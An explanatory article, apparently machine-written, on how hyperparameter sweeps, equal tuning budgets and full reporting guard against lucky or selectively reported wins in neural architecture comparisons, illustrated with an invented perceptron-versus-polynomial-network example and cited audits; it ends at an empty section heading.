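# Hyperparameter Sweeps as a Guard Against Selective Reporting in Neural Architecture Comparisons, and What Wide Grids Cost

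## How an architecture comparison can be won by luck

A hyperparameter sweep is a planned series of experiments in which researchers train one neural network design under many settings and record how well each version performs. Engineers mostly use sweeps to find good settings, but in research papers sweeps can also serve as evidence that one design beats another. Sweeping both designs makes the claim less likely to rest on a single lucky choice of settings.

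### Terms, and an invented example

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, into an output, such as a label. It contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training corrects them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. The network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. Before training begins, people have to choose other numbers, called hyperparameters, such as how many layers to use and how large each correcting step should be (the learning rate). One complete choice of hyperparameters is a configuration.

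Training the same configuration twice rarely gives the same score, because training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes those random choices. Retraining with a different seed shows how much of a score is due to chance.

To score a network fairly, researchers hold some data back from training. They use one part, the validation set, to pick a configuration, and then score that configuration once on another part, the test set. Picking on the test set gives an inflated score, because the winner is partly whichever configuration happened to suit those particular examples. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019), a half-joking catalogue of bad practice, lists this mistake second.

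A trial is the training and scoring of one configuration; repeats with new seeds are counted separately, as runs. A grid is a sweep that tries every combination of the listed values, so five depths and five widths make 25 trials. An architecture's tuning budget is the number of trials (or the amount of compute) used to find good settings for it. The baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "an experimental control" and not merely a competitor.

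The discussion below uses an invented example, with invented numbers. It compares a plain multilayer perceptron, the oldest common kind of network, with a new design in which every connection applies a learned polynomial. The perceptron's units sit in layers. Each unit multiplies every number x from the previous layer by a weight w, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The perceptron has two size settings, depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of units in a layer). In the new design, each connection replaces wx with something like ax + bx² + cx³, and training finds a, b and c. This network also has a third size setting, the degree, which is the highest power in the polynomial.

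Two architectures can be compared at the same width or with the same number of weights. Where 64 units feed 64 others, there are 4,096 connections, so the perceptron has 4,096 weights to learn and a polynomial network of degree 3 has 12,288. Both ways of matching them are defensible, and they may produce different winners.

### Three routes to a false win

Suppose a researcher designs a polynomial network and compares it with another architecture. The researcher trains both at depth 3 and width 64, sets the polynomial network's degree to 3, and gets 92% accuracy for the polynomial network and 90% for the other. The researcher could have gotten this result even if the two architectures were equally good.

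An architecture can win a comparison because the chosen settings happen to suit it. The polynomial network may win at depth 3 and width 64 but lose at width 256. A single pair of scores compares two configurations and is weak evidence about the two families they come from. The random seed also affects the result. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, trained an image-recognition network 74 times and a reading-comprehension network 370 times with the hyperparameters fixed. The middle half of the accuracies spanned 0.98 points for the first network and 1.20 for the second, about as much as the median gap between successive published results on the same two datasets (0.86 and 1.15 points).

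The favourite may also have been tuned better. Our researcher has spent weeks with the polynomial network, adjusting the learning rate whenever training stalled, but took the perceptron's settings from a software library. Minhas and colleagues describe this practice of running a grid search for one's own model while using default values for everyone else's. Unequal tuning can be enough to undermine a whole line of results. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) cites a re-examination of neural recommendation systems (which suggest films or products) in which simpler methods could often beat six of the seven reproducible neural approaches.

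A researcher may also have tried 25 versions of the new design and reported only the best. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "golden seed" when the trials are of different random seeds, and cites a case in which the best of 10,000 seeds gave a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The unreported trials can also be other teams' work. If twenty teams each try one idea and only the team with a good score writes it up, the literature contains the best of twenty, even though no single team has hidden anything. Published accuracies for recognising brain disorders tend to fall as studies get larger, although more data should raise them. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) explains the pattern with a model in which teams overfit small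 datasets and publish only scores above a threshold.

None of this requires anyone to cheat. Leech and colleagues classify under-tuning a baseline as plausibly accidental, but they do not classify keeping a golden seed or leaving out negative results that way. A researcher who drops 24 trials knows about them but may not mean to mislead, particularly where everyone does the same. Bajgar and colleagues looked at more than ten papers on one popular reading-comprehension dataset and found that most gave only the best single model's score, without mentioning how many experiments had been run.

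Researchers can produce a false win by accident, as Zhang and Zhao (2026) found when they caught errors in their own comparison. *Winning by Peeking* describes their tool for automatically picking and tuning models, which appeared to beat two established tools, coming first on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But the tool had been choosing its models on the test data. It also checked its 60-second time limit only before starting each model, so it ran for a median of 120 seconds while its rivals took 62 and 70. When they corrected both faults and re-ran part of the comparison, the win rate on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Peeking at the test data accounted for only 4.8 points of the fall. Most of the rest came from the extra computing time, which had given their tool a tuning advantage. The study compared tuning tools rather than architectures, but the same accident could happen in an architecture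 comparison.

### What the best of many trials is worth

How much can trying more often buy? There is a standard calculation, which Bajgar and colleagues apply to networks. Treat each trial's score as an independent random draw from the same distribution, and let F(x) be the probability that one draw comes out at or below x. The best of k draws is at or below x only if all k of them are, and the probability of that is F(x) multiplied by itself k times. From there one gets the average value of the best draw, writing f for the density that belongs to F:

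$$E[\text{best of } k] = \int x \, k \, f(x) \, F(x)^{k-1} \, dx$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the integral equals m plus s times a constant that depends only on k. *Show Your Work* (2019) uses the same idea to report the expected best validation score after each number of random trials.

| Trials (k) | Average best score, above the mean | Chance of beating an equally good rival that had one trial |
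|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16 s | 83% |
| 25 | 1.97 s | 96% |
| 100 | 2.51 s | 99% |

Suppose the two invented architectures both average 90% over their configurations, with a standard deviation of one point, so neither is better. The researcher tries the perceptron once and the polynomial network 25 times. On average, the perceptron scores 90.0% and the best of the 25 polynomial networks scores 91.97%. This difference is the two-point win in the table above, and it comes entirely from the number of attempts.

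The last column does not depend on the scores following a bell curve. All 26 draws come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the polynomial network, with 25 of them, has a 25 in 26 chance of winning. Additional trials have diminishing returns, and going from 25 to 100 raises the expected best score by only about half a standard deviation. That is still the advantage a polynomial network gets from a grid of five depths, five widths and four degrees over a perceptron, which has no degree to vary and so gets only 25 trials.

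A clean test set removes only some kinds of luck. Suppose the researcher picks the best configuration on validation data and scores it on test data. Bajgar and colleagues show that, under the normal model, the advantage that carries over to the test set is proportional to the correlation between validation and test scores. In their two experiments where only the seed varied, that correlation was 0.10 and 0.18, so the best of 25 runs would keep an advantage of roughly 0.2 to 0.35 s. When they also varied the hyperparameters of the reading-comprehension network, the correlation rose to 0.83, and about 1.6 s would survive. More of the advantage survives because a better learning rate is better on any data. The winning configuration then really does beat the one perceptron it faced, but the conclusion about architectures is still false, because 25 trials of the perceptron would have found a good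 learning rate for it too. Testing on more fresh data would not expose this error.

Real sweeps break the assumptions behind the table, and mostly in ways that change the size of the effect and not its direction.

- The trials are seldom independent. Neighbouring points in a grid, such as widths 64 and 96, tend to score alike, so 25 of them offer fewer than 25 separate chances. Search methods that use earlier scores to decide what to try next break independence too, and there the later trials come from a better region than the earlier ones, so the formula may come out too low.
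- Configurations also share their held-out examples. If the validation set happens to be easy, every score rises together and the ranking hardly moves. Zhang and Zhao measured the bias from choosing on test data in their own tool at 0.27 accuracy points at most, about five times smaller than the usual approximation for independent normal draws. (Some of that discrepancy is the approximation itself, which for 25 draws gives 2.54 s where the exact average is 1.97 s.)
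- Scores are not normal. Accuracy has a ceiling, and a few bad settings can produce a long tail of failures at the bottom. With random hyperparameters, the reading-comprehension network's expected score rose from 61.3% for one trial to 63.3% for the best of five, and then only to 63.5% for the best of twenty. A bell curve matched to the first rise would have predicted about 64.5% at twenty.
- Two architectures seldom have the same spread. A design that is touchy about its settings has a larger s, and so gains more from the same number of trials than a steady one does.

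The table is best read as a warning about the direction of the effect. Measuring its size requires the scores from the sweep itself.

### How often it happens: one field under audit

Almost nobody can count false wins directly, since that means redoing other people's experiments with a properly tuned baseline. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) came close in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, which covers one area of physics, the use of machine learning to solve partial differential equations. These equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change through space and time. Conventional programs called numerical solvers have solved them for decades, but neural networks might do it faster.

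McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article, up to 1 April 2023, that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a proxy for speed, with that of a standard numerical solver. They excluded physics-informed neural networks, a popular family of methods, because these were already known to lose to standard solvers on this kind of problem. Of the 82 remaining articles, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver, four reported doing worse, and two had similar or mixed results.

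McGreivy and Hakim then checked the 76 winners against two rules. Rule 1 requires a comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time. A solver can always run faster by giving a rougher answer, so timing a very precise solver against an imprecise network unfairly favors the network. Rule 2 requires the solver to be an efficient one for the equation being solved. Sixty of the 76 articles, or 79%, broke at least one rule and so had a weak baseline. Two more were doubtful and 14 passed. They generally gave articles the benefit of the doubt, which makes the 79% more believable, although the judgements were their own. The articles that passed also tended to report smaller improvements.

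McGreivy and Hakim also reproduced the results of ten articles against stronger baselines. The stronger solver beat the network in seven of them. One network that had seemed 12 times faster than its baseline was 35 to 500 times slower than a better solver. In the other three, the network stayed ahead by a smaller margin, and two claimed thousandfold speedups fell to sevenfold. Seven in ten is not an estimate for the field, because they mostly chose highly cited articles on simple problems.

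They also checked whether negative results were going unreported. In a random sample of the field, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results, and 220 of those (94.8%) mentioned only positive ones. None mentioned only negative ones. For a sharper test, they compared the 76 winning articles with 60 articles on physics-informed networks. They argue that the researchers in the second group knew their method was slower than a standard solver. The abstract gave the relative speed or amount of computation in 80% of the first group and 8% of the second.

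That contrast is striking but somewhat unfair, because an article could enter the first group only by making a speed comparison somewhere, while the second group had no such condition. More tellingly, 53 of the 60 articles on the slower method never gave the comparison anywhere in the text. McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence of reporting bias, not proof, and attribute it to "both good intentions and perverse incentives": people who hope to show that machine learning is useful are less interested in writing up cases where it isn't, and journals and employers reward them for it.

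The baselines in the audit were numerical solvers, not networks, so the 79% figure doesn't establish how often one network beats another unfairly. But the same mechanism applies to the perceptron and its polynomial rival. A solver's resolution is a setting much like a network's width, and an article that breaks rule 1 has left its baseline badly tuned.

Later surveys come closer to comparing networks, but each measures something other than uneven tuning. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 conference on medical imaging. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the papers on classifying images and 10% of those on outlining structures in them backed the claim with a significance test. Christodoulou and colleagues also estimated the probability that the top two methods were in the wrong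 order by chance. It exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the outlining papers. This does not mean that 86% of the claims were false, and the estimate relies on an assumption, drawn from other data, about how often two models succeed on the same images. The estimate also covers only the luck of a small test set, and uneven tuning would add to the risk of a wrong ranking.

The winner can also change with the task. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, re-examined the published result tables of several benchmark collections. The Fourier neural operator, an architecture made for such equations, beat the older U-Net on all eleven tasks in one collection, on 43% of the tasks in another, and on 20% in a third. Anyone who had used only the first collection would have reported in good faith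 that the Fourier neural operator won every task.

A similar pattern seems to appear outside neural networks. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) audited research on SMOTE, a technique that adds artificial examples of a rare class to a dataset. New variants beat the original in 79.0% of the decided comparisons in papers by the variants' own inventors, but independent studies found that the gains shrank once the models were strong and well tuned. None of these surveys reports a rate of false wins between architectures under equal tuning.

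### What a sweep is meant to do about it

A researcher comparing a polynomial network with another architecture can guard against a lucky choice of settings by training both over a range of depths and widths, and the polynomial network over several degrees. If the polynomial network wins at most sizes, its advantage does not depend on choosing depth 3 and width 64. The sweep will also reveal if it wins only at that size. Repeating some configurations with new seeds shows which gaps are larger than the chance variation between runs.

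To keep a favoured architecture from winning only because it was better tuned, researchers give the perceptron its own planned search with a comparable tuning budget. They then choose its learning rate from the results of that search instead of using a library's default.

Unreported trials are harder to guard against with a sweep, because a sweep adds trials. By the arithmetic above, a researcher who runs 100 and reports only the best is more likely to win by luck. Fixing the list of configurations beforehand and publishing every score protects against this. Readers then know k for each architecture and can easily spot a missing cell in the grid.

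The choice of which hyperparameter values to sweep can also sway the result, whether by luck or on purpose. One reasonable range of learning rates may favour the perceptron and another the polynomial network, which is called hyperparameter deception. A sweep also can't correct a poor choice of baseline. The articles that broke McGreivy and Hakim's rule 2 compared their methods with the wrong solver, and tuning that solver more carefully would not have fixed the comparison. Similarly, if a third kind of network already beats the perceptron on the researcher's task, tuning the perceptron will not reveal it.

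## Choosing what to vary: depth, width, degree and training settings

A researcher comparing a perceptron with a polynomial network can't sweep everything, so the first decision is what role each setting will play. In *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a page of Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023) sort hyperparameters into scientific, nuisance and fixed ones.

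### Compared, retuned and fixed settings

A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the researcher wants to measure. A nuisance hyperparameter is of no interest in itself, but the researcher has to retune it at every value of the scientific ones for the comparison to be fair. A fixed hyperparameter keeps one value throughout. Plainer names for the three are compared, retuned and fixed settings.

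Google gives the example of varying the number of hidden layers to test whether a deeper network has a lower validation error. The learning rate needs retuning at each depth because the best rate generally depends on the architecture. The activation function (the curve that each perceptron unit applies) can stay fixed if earlier experiments showed that the best choice doesn't depend on depth, or if the researcher is content with a conclusion that covers only that function.

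The same setting can play different parts in different experiments. If our researcher asks at which sizes the polynomial network wins, depth and width are compared settings, and each pair needs its own search for a learning rate. If the question is which architecture can reach the higher score, depth and width are retuned along with the learning rate, and only the best configuration of each architecture counts. The polynomial network could win on one question and lose on the other, so the researcher should pick the question before seeing any scores. For the first question, the plan for the invented comparison might look like this:

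| Setting | Part | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Compared | This is the claim |
| Depth and width | Compared | Shows at which sizes the claim holds |
| Degree | Compared, polynomial network only | The perceptron has none |
| Learning rate | Retuned | The best value changes with architecture and size |
| Weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) | Retuned | The best value typically changes with size |
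| Optimizer, batch size, dataset | Fixed | Too costly to vary, so the claim covers only these |

Degree is what Google calls a conditional hyperparameter, one that exists only for some values of the setting being compared. The guide also warns against treating two conditional hyperparameters as the same because they share a name. For example, the learning rates that work for two optimizers, Nesterov momentum and Adam, typically differ by several orders of magnitude. The best learning rates for two architectures trained with the same optimizer will usually be closer than that, but the perceptron's is still only a guess at the polynomial network's.

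With unlimited computing, it would be best to retune every setting other than those being compared, because the conclusion would then not depend on any fixed setting. On a real budget, each extra retuned setting spreads the trials more thinly and makes it more likely that one architecture never gets a good configuration. Google recommends starting with all of these settings retuned, then fixing the ones for which the added caveat is less of a burden than the extra computing needed to tune them. Optimizer settings such as the learning rate should be among the last to be fixed, because they tend to interact most with other changes.

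Each fixed setting narrows the claim. "Polynomial networks beat perceptrons" becomes "polynomial networks beat perceptrons on this dataset, with Adam, at batch size 128". The dataset is easy to overlook because it is rarely thought of as a hyperparameter. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) trained the same 500 image-recognition networks, with randomly drawn depths and widths, on nine datasets. Networks that did well on ImageNet also did well on photographs of insects. On photographs of power lines and on natural scenes, the ranking tended to reverse, and some of the best ImageNet networks did extremely poorly. Depth and width were the architecture settings most sensitive to the change of dataset. Cutting ImageNet down to two of its thousand classes made the networks' errors practically independent of their errors on the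 full version. Even a dense depth-by-width sweep on one dataset is therefore evidence only about that dataset.

### What the three size settings change

Each hidden layer works on the output of the layer before it, so a deep network can build a complicated function out of simple pieces. However, the layers must run one after another, and the corrections made in training must pass back through all of them. A wider network passes more numbers from each layer to the next. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of connections, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it.

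At degree 1, each connection computes a straight line, and at degree d it computes a curve that can turn up to d − 1 times. Degree also interacts with depth, because feeding one polynomial into another multiplies their degrees. The invented network with three hidden layers has four sets of connections, so at degree 3 its output can be a polynomial of degree 3⁴ = 81 in the inputs, and at degree 5 it can reach degree 625. An input of 1.1 raised to the 81st power is already about 2,250, so small changes to the coefficients can produce huge changes in the output. This is a good reason to retune the learning rate at every degree as well as every depth.

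The best-known real networks similar to this invented design are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which also put a learned curve on every connection. The curve is usually a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces joined smoothly at the points of a grid. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, explain that a KAN of splines alone would collapse into one high-order polynomial, so the standard version adds a fixed non-polynomial curve to every connection. In their formula, a spline of order K on a grid of G intervals has G + K coefficients, and two more parameters scale the spline and the fixed curve.

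| Design | Numbers to learn per connection | Between two layers of width w | At w = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1 | w² | 4,096 |
| Polynomial network of degree d | d + 1 | w²(d + 1) | 16,384 at d = 3 |
| Spline KAN | G + K + 2 | w²(G + K + 2) | 32,768 at G = K = 3 |

These counts leave out the input and output layers and the perceptron's one offset per unit. The polynomial network's count is higher than the 12,288 given earlier because each connection now has a constant term as well as x, x² and x³. The constants feeding one unit add up to a single offset, so 64 constants would have the same effect as the 4,096. It is still accurate to report 16,384 parameters per layer, but a rival matched to that figure gets somewhat more parameters than it would if the software left out the constants.

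The number of coefficients a higher degree adds also depends on where the polynomial is applied. *Degree-Optimized Cumulative Polynomial Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Vanherreweghe, Pira and Rebentrost, 2025) proposes CP-KAN, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a perceptron does, and then passes the sum through a polynomial. The polynomials add only w(d + 1) coefficients to a layer, or 256 at width 64 and degree 3. Going from degree 3 to degree 5 adds 128 coefficients per layer in CP-KAN and 8,192 in the invented design.

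### Three ways to match size, and three different rivals

Suppose a researcher wants to compare a polynomial network of width 64 and degree 3 with a perceptron of the same depth and size. The researcher has to decide which measure of size to match.

If the two should have the same number of parameters, the perceptron needs w² = 16,384, so its width is 128.

Matching on arithmetic operations requires counting the operations in each connection. A perceptron connection takes one multiplication and one addition. The polynomial, written as a + x(b + x(c + dx)), takes three multiplications and three additions, plus one addition to add the result to the unit's total. These seven operations are 3.5 times as many, so the perceptron needs w² = 3.5 × 4,096, a width of about 120. If the program instead uses Chebyshev polynomials (which stay between −1 and 1 as long as their input does) and recomputes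 them on every connection, the count rises to about 12 operations and the matched width to 157.

Training time has to be measured directly, because graphics processors run plain weighted sums through highly optimised routines, and custom polynomial layers rarely have equivalent ones. For example, again with invented numbers, one pass through the training data might take 30 seconds for the polynomial network and 10, 12 and 30 seconds for perceptrons of width 64, 128 and 256. The perceptron with the same training time is then the one of width 256, which has four times as many parameters as the polynomial network.

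| What the two networks share (invented example) | Perceptron's width | Perceptron's accuracy | Polynomial network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 64 | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Operations | 120 | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| Parameters | 128 | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Training time | 256 | 92.4% | 92.0% |

The polynomial network wins by two points, wins narrowly or loses, depending on which quantity is matched between the networks. Parameter count matters most where memory is short or where a small dataset makes extra parameters risky. Operation count measures computation independently of the machine. Running time measures how long the user waits, though better code could change it. Matching parameter counts still leaves depth and width to be chosen, since four perceptron layers of width 64 have as many weights as one of width 128.

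Published comparisons use several of these rules. Tuggener and colleagues kept only networks that needed 360 to 400 million operations. Vanherreweghe and colleagues aimed for about 10,000 parameters in each neural network unless they stated otherwise. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Low-Data Regimes*, gave KANs and perceptrons the same depth and width and reported the parameter counts alongside: at depth 3 and width 2 on simulated data, the KAN had 192 and the perceptron 27. (The formula above gives at most 128 for a KAN of that size, so the software probably counted other stored numbers too, such as the grid points.)

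The choice of matching rule matters less with a sweep. If researchers are already training perceptrons at widths from 64 to 256, they can plot the same scores against parameters, operations and time in three graphs, and readers can pick the match that suits their purpose.

### Evidence on degree

Limited evidence suggests that accuracy can fall as the degree rises. Pourkamali-Anaraki trained KANs of depth 2 and width 2 with spline orders from 1 to 5, where the order is the degree of the spline's pieces. The main test used a cancer-detection dataset of 569 samples, and each setting had 25 repeats with new random data splits and starting weights. The median accuracy was highest at order 2 (0.959) and lowest at order 5 (0.929). A perceptron of the same depth and width, with a small adjustable curve in each unit, reached 0.965.

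The repeats make this much better evidence than a single run per order, but the differences are small. With 30% of the samples held out, as elsewhere in the study, each test set has about 171 samples, so the drop from order 2 to order 5 is about five samples and the perceptron's lead over the best KAN is one. On a second dataset, of 104 plastic parts from three models of 3D printer, accuracy varied so much between repeats that no order looked reliable. Most orders came close to perfect accuracy in some repeats, but even at order 1 a noticeable number of runs fell below 0.8.

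The larger problem is that Pourkamali-Anaraki varied the spline order but trained every network for 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.05, which fixed the setting most likely to interact with order. High orders may overfit small datasets, which is the natural reading, or they may just need smaller steps. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Pourkamali-Anaraki calls for a fuller study of learning rate, training length and grid size. The result also applies only partly to plain polynomials, because a spline of order 1, unlike a polynomial of degree 1, can still bend at each grid point.

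Vanherreweghe and colleagues varied the maximum degree of CP-KAN on two sets of small images, handwritten digits and everyday objects. They report that very high degrees can hurt accuracy, and that their method for assigning a degree to each unit often assigned low ones. This agrees with the KAN result but supports it only weakly, because networks that do badly on an easy dataset are poor evidence of how degree affects well-trained ones. In the grid search on the digits, the best of four assignment methods reached 37.48% accuracy, and the other three were close to the 10% or so expected from guessing.

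Their experiments also include a real case of the search advantage that varying degree can give a model. In one comparison on financial data, CP-KAN's grid had two degree settings with three values each, which multiplied its size by nine, to 72 configurations, compared with 36 for the perceptron.

### Depth against width: a reversal and a plateau

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, make a bold claim about depth. They trained 30 transformers (the architecture behind most large language models) and concluded that beyond a critical depth, which grows slowly with width, extra layers make a model worse. Eighteen of the networks form a grid of small models. The main exhibit is the series at width 512, where a lower loss means better prediction of text:

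| Depth | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 58 | 64 | 77 | 90 | 102 | 127 | 153 |
| Loss | 3.945 | 3.793 | 3.543 | 3.473 | 3.435 | 3.468 | 3.441 |

The loss falls as depth increases to 16 layers, rises by 0.033 at 24 and drops by 0.027 at 32. Fahim and Karim predicted a critical depth of about 15 at this width and take the rise at 24 layers as direct confirmation. They suggest that by 32 layers the added capacity has begun to offset the harm.

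Every network used the same peak learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴, with no retuning. Google uses the question of whether more layers help to show why the learning rate needs retuning. If deeper networks do best with smaller steps, or tolerate only a narrow range of step sizes, the 24-layer network was at a disadvantage unrelated to what 24 layers can achieve.

Fahim and Karim also trained each of their 30 networks with only one seed, 42, reasoning that this isolates the effect of architecture from training noise. It doesn't, because networks of different sizes need different numbers of random weights and so don't share a starting point. Each result still depends partly on chance, and using a single seed hides how much. The standard errors they attach to their biggest models don't measure this variation, because they come from fluctuations of the loss near the end of a single run, and a second run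 might have settled at a different loss.

Another reason to doubt the 0.033 effect is that the formula Fahim and Karim fitted to all 30 networks has a typical error of 0.113, more than three times the rise it is supposed to explain. Also, only width 512 goes past 16 layers in the small grid, so the whole reversal depends on two networks.

At most, the small grid shows that one 24-layer network did slightly worse than one 16-layer network at a learning rate that may have suited neither. The 32-layer network came within 0.006 of the 16-layer one. If depth itself were harmful, or if the learning rate became steadily less suitable as layers were added, the 32-layer network should probably have done worse than the 24-layer one. It did better, so the drop at 24 layers looks more like chance.

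The results for the larger models are harder to dismiss as chance. At about 1.1 billion parameters, the losses at 12, 24, 48, 64 and 80 layers were 2.847, 2.821, 2.839, 2.897 and 2.978, and the series at 3 billion has the same smooth U shape. But in these series Fahim and Karim made the deeper networks narrower to keep the parameter count roughly constant, so the curves compare deep, narrow networks with shallow, wide ones of equal size. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't show whether adding layers hurts. The learning rate was also still fixed, so the curves are about equally consistent with depth itself hurting performance and with the learning rate becoming less suitable as depth increases.

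The networks in the 7-billion-parameter pair are not evenly matched either. The 32-layer network beat the 64-layer one by 0.119, but the deeper network had 7% fewer parameters and about 10% less training compute. One passage gives the deeper network more parameters, but the paper's formula, 12DW² + 2VW for depth D, width W and a vocabulary of V word pieces, supports the smaller figure. In the small grid, the network with width 512 and 16 layers has 102 million parameters, and by the same formula about half of them are in the tables that turn word pieces into numbers and back. The 24-layer network at the same width therefore has 25% more parameters in total but 50% more in its layers.

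A proper test of the reversal would use five learning rates and three seeds at each of the depths 16, 24 and 32. That makes 45 runs, compared with the three that Fahim and Karim have. Methods for transferring a learning rate between model sizes could reduce the number needed.

Yang, Malpica-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *MPINeuralODE*, ran a smaller sweep on networks that learn how predator and prey populations rise and fall. They trained the baseline at five depths (2 to 6 hidden layers) and four widths (32 to 256 units). Error fell up to about four layers and 128 units, and beyond that the larger networks differed by no more than the variation between seeds. So they chose the smallest network on this plateau and used it for every method they compared. Because they picked it using only the baseline, the choice didn't favour their own method.

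This claim is easier to believe than the reversal at width 512, because it doesn't depend on a small difference between two networks and Yang and colleagues could compare the differences with the variation between seeds. But it shares a weakness with the reversal, because they kept all other settings fixed during the sweep. Larger networks might have left the plateau if each had its own learning rate. In a separate check on their final method, varying the learning rate changed the validation error by up to 35% from its best value, compared with 18% for depth and 12% for width. The three ranges aren't comparable (the learning rate varied a hundredfold, the width eightfold and the depth threefold), but the figures suggest that the learning rate's effect isn't minor.

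Their paper also shows why a sweep should define depth. It describes a network with four hidden layers of 128 units and about 67,000 parameters. With two inputs and two outputs, four such layers give about 50,000 parameters, and five give about 67,000. Some people count layers of units and others count the sets of weights between them, and the two counts differ by one.

Depth can be chosen during training instead of swept. Bagrow and Bongard attach an output to every layer of a KAN and select among them during training, with a penalty on complexity. This removes one dimension from the grid but adds new settings, such as the schedule that gradually makes the choice firmer. For a fair comparison, the perceptron would need the same treatment.

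### How much architecture explains depends on what else varies

One might hope to settle in advance whether architecture or training settings deserve more of the trials. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, seems to offer an answer. Two AI agents designed and ran 10,469 experiments on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. Li took 838 of them, all run after the team had repaired several bugs, and sorted them into 12 groups by architecture. The measure is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between the groups:

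$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between architectures}}{\text{total variation}}$$

The result was 0.94, which Li interprets as architecture explaining 94% of the variance and hyperparameters 6%. But the groups varied greatly in size because the agents kept returning to designs that worked. When Li drew ten experiments from each of 11 groups, architecture's share fell to 50%.

This figure can change a lot with the range of settings tried. In a hypothetical comparison with equal numbers of each architecture, polynomial networks average 92% and perceptrons 90%. Each average is one point from the overall mean, so the variance between architectures is 1. If scores within each architecture have a standard deviation of one point, architecture's share of the variance is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. With the same two-point gap between architectures, the share rises to 0.94 if the researcher tries only settings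 close to good ones and the standard deviation shrinks to a quarter of a point. It falls to 0.10 if a wide range of learning rates raises the standard deviation to three points.

In Li's analysis, "architecture" also covers two things: a frozen, already trained network that turned video frames into numbers (the backbone) and a smaller network trained on top of it (the encoder). Among the 2,039 experiments that used the most successful backbone, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance, so most of the effect came from the choice of backbone. The backbones differed in their earlier training as well as their design. The most successful one was trained on video, while the agents' main alternatives were trained on still images. On a second collision dataset, with just 31 experiments, a different backbone performed best.

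Our researcher can't reuse a figure from any of these results. A perceptron and a polynomial network trained from scratch don't differ in either of the ways that mattered most in the dashcam experiments. The share of the variation in results that architecture explains in a sweep of these two networks will also depend heavily on how wide a range of learning rates the researcher allows.

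## Setting the range and spacing of the grid

A researcher who retunes the learning rate for each network has to choose the grid's lowest value, its highest value and the step between neighbouring values. The sweep guards against a lucky choice only within that range, and only as finely as the step allows. If the polynomial network trains well only at learning rates that fall between two grid points, its scores will be as bad as if nobody had tuned it.

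### The chance of stepping over a good setting

Researchers usually compare learning rates by ratio and count in decades, where one decade is a factor of ten. Suppose a network trains well only inside a window *a* decades wide, and the grid points lie *b* decades apart. If *a* is at least *b*, some grid point always lands in the window, provided the range covers it. If *a* is smaller than *b*, picture sliding the whole grid sideways through one full step. A grid point lies inside the window for *a* of those *b* decades, so a randomly placed grid misses with probability

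$$P(\text{miss}) = 1 - \frac{a}{b}$$

A window of learning rates 0.3 decades wide spans about a factor of two. A grid with one point per decade (0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and so on) has a 1 − 0.3/1, or 70%, chance of missing it.

Although nobody places a grid at random, the rule is a fair guide for a design that nobody has tuned before, because round numbers like 0.001 have no particular connection with where a new architecture's window lies. The rule is probably too pessimistic for an established design, because people adopted the customary values after they worked well for existing networks. In the invented comparison, using those values favours the perceptron.

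The same grid can also be ample for one architecture and hopeless for the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the perceptron trains well across 1.2 decades and the polynomial network across only 0.3:

| Step between points | Points needed for three decades | Perceptron's chance of a miss | Polynomial network's chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decade | 4 | 0% | 70% |
| 0.5 decades | 7 | 0% | 40% |
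| 0.3 decades | 11 | 0% | 0% |

A coarse grid is more likely to miss when several settings have narrow windows. If weight decay also had a window of 0.3 decades, unrelated to the first, a grid with one point per decade in each setting would contain a good combination 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The first window may also move as the network gets wider. If its positions at five widths were unrelated, the coarse grid would find it at 1.5 widths on average. The researcher would see a polynomial network that works at one or two widths and fails at the rest, and might publish that as a finding about width.

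Many networks get gradually worse away from their best learning rate instead of failing outright. A simple model is that the score drops by *cd*², where *d* is the distance from the best rate in decades. The nearest grid point is at most *b*/2 away, so the score drops by at most *cb*²/4. If accuracy drops four points a full decade from the best rate (*c* = 4), a one-decade grid can lose up to one point and a half-decade grid up to a quarter of a point. For an architecture with four times the sensitivity (*c* = 16), both maximum losses are four times as large.

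### A narrow window on a memory test

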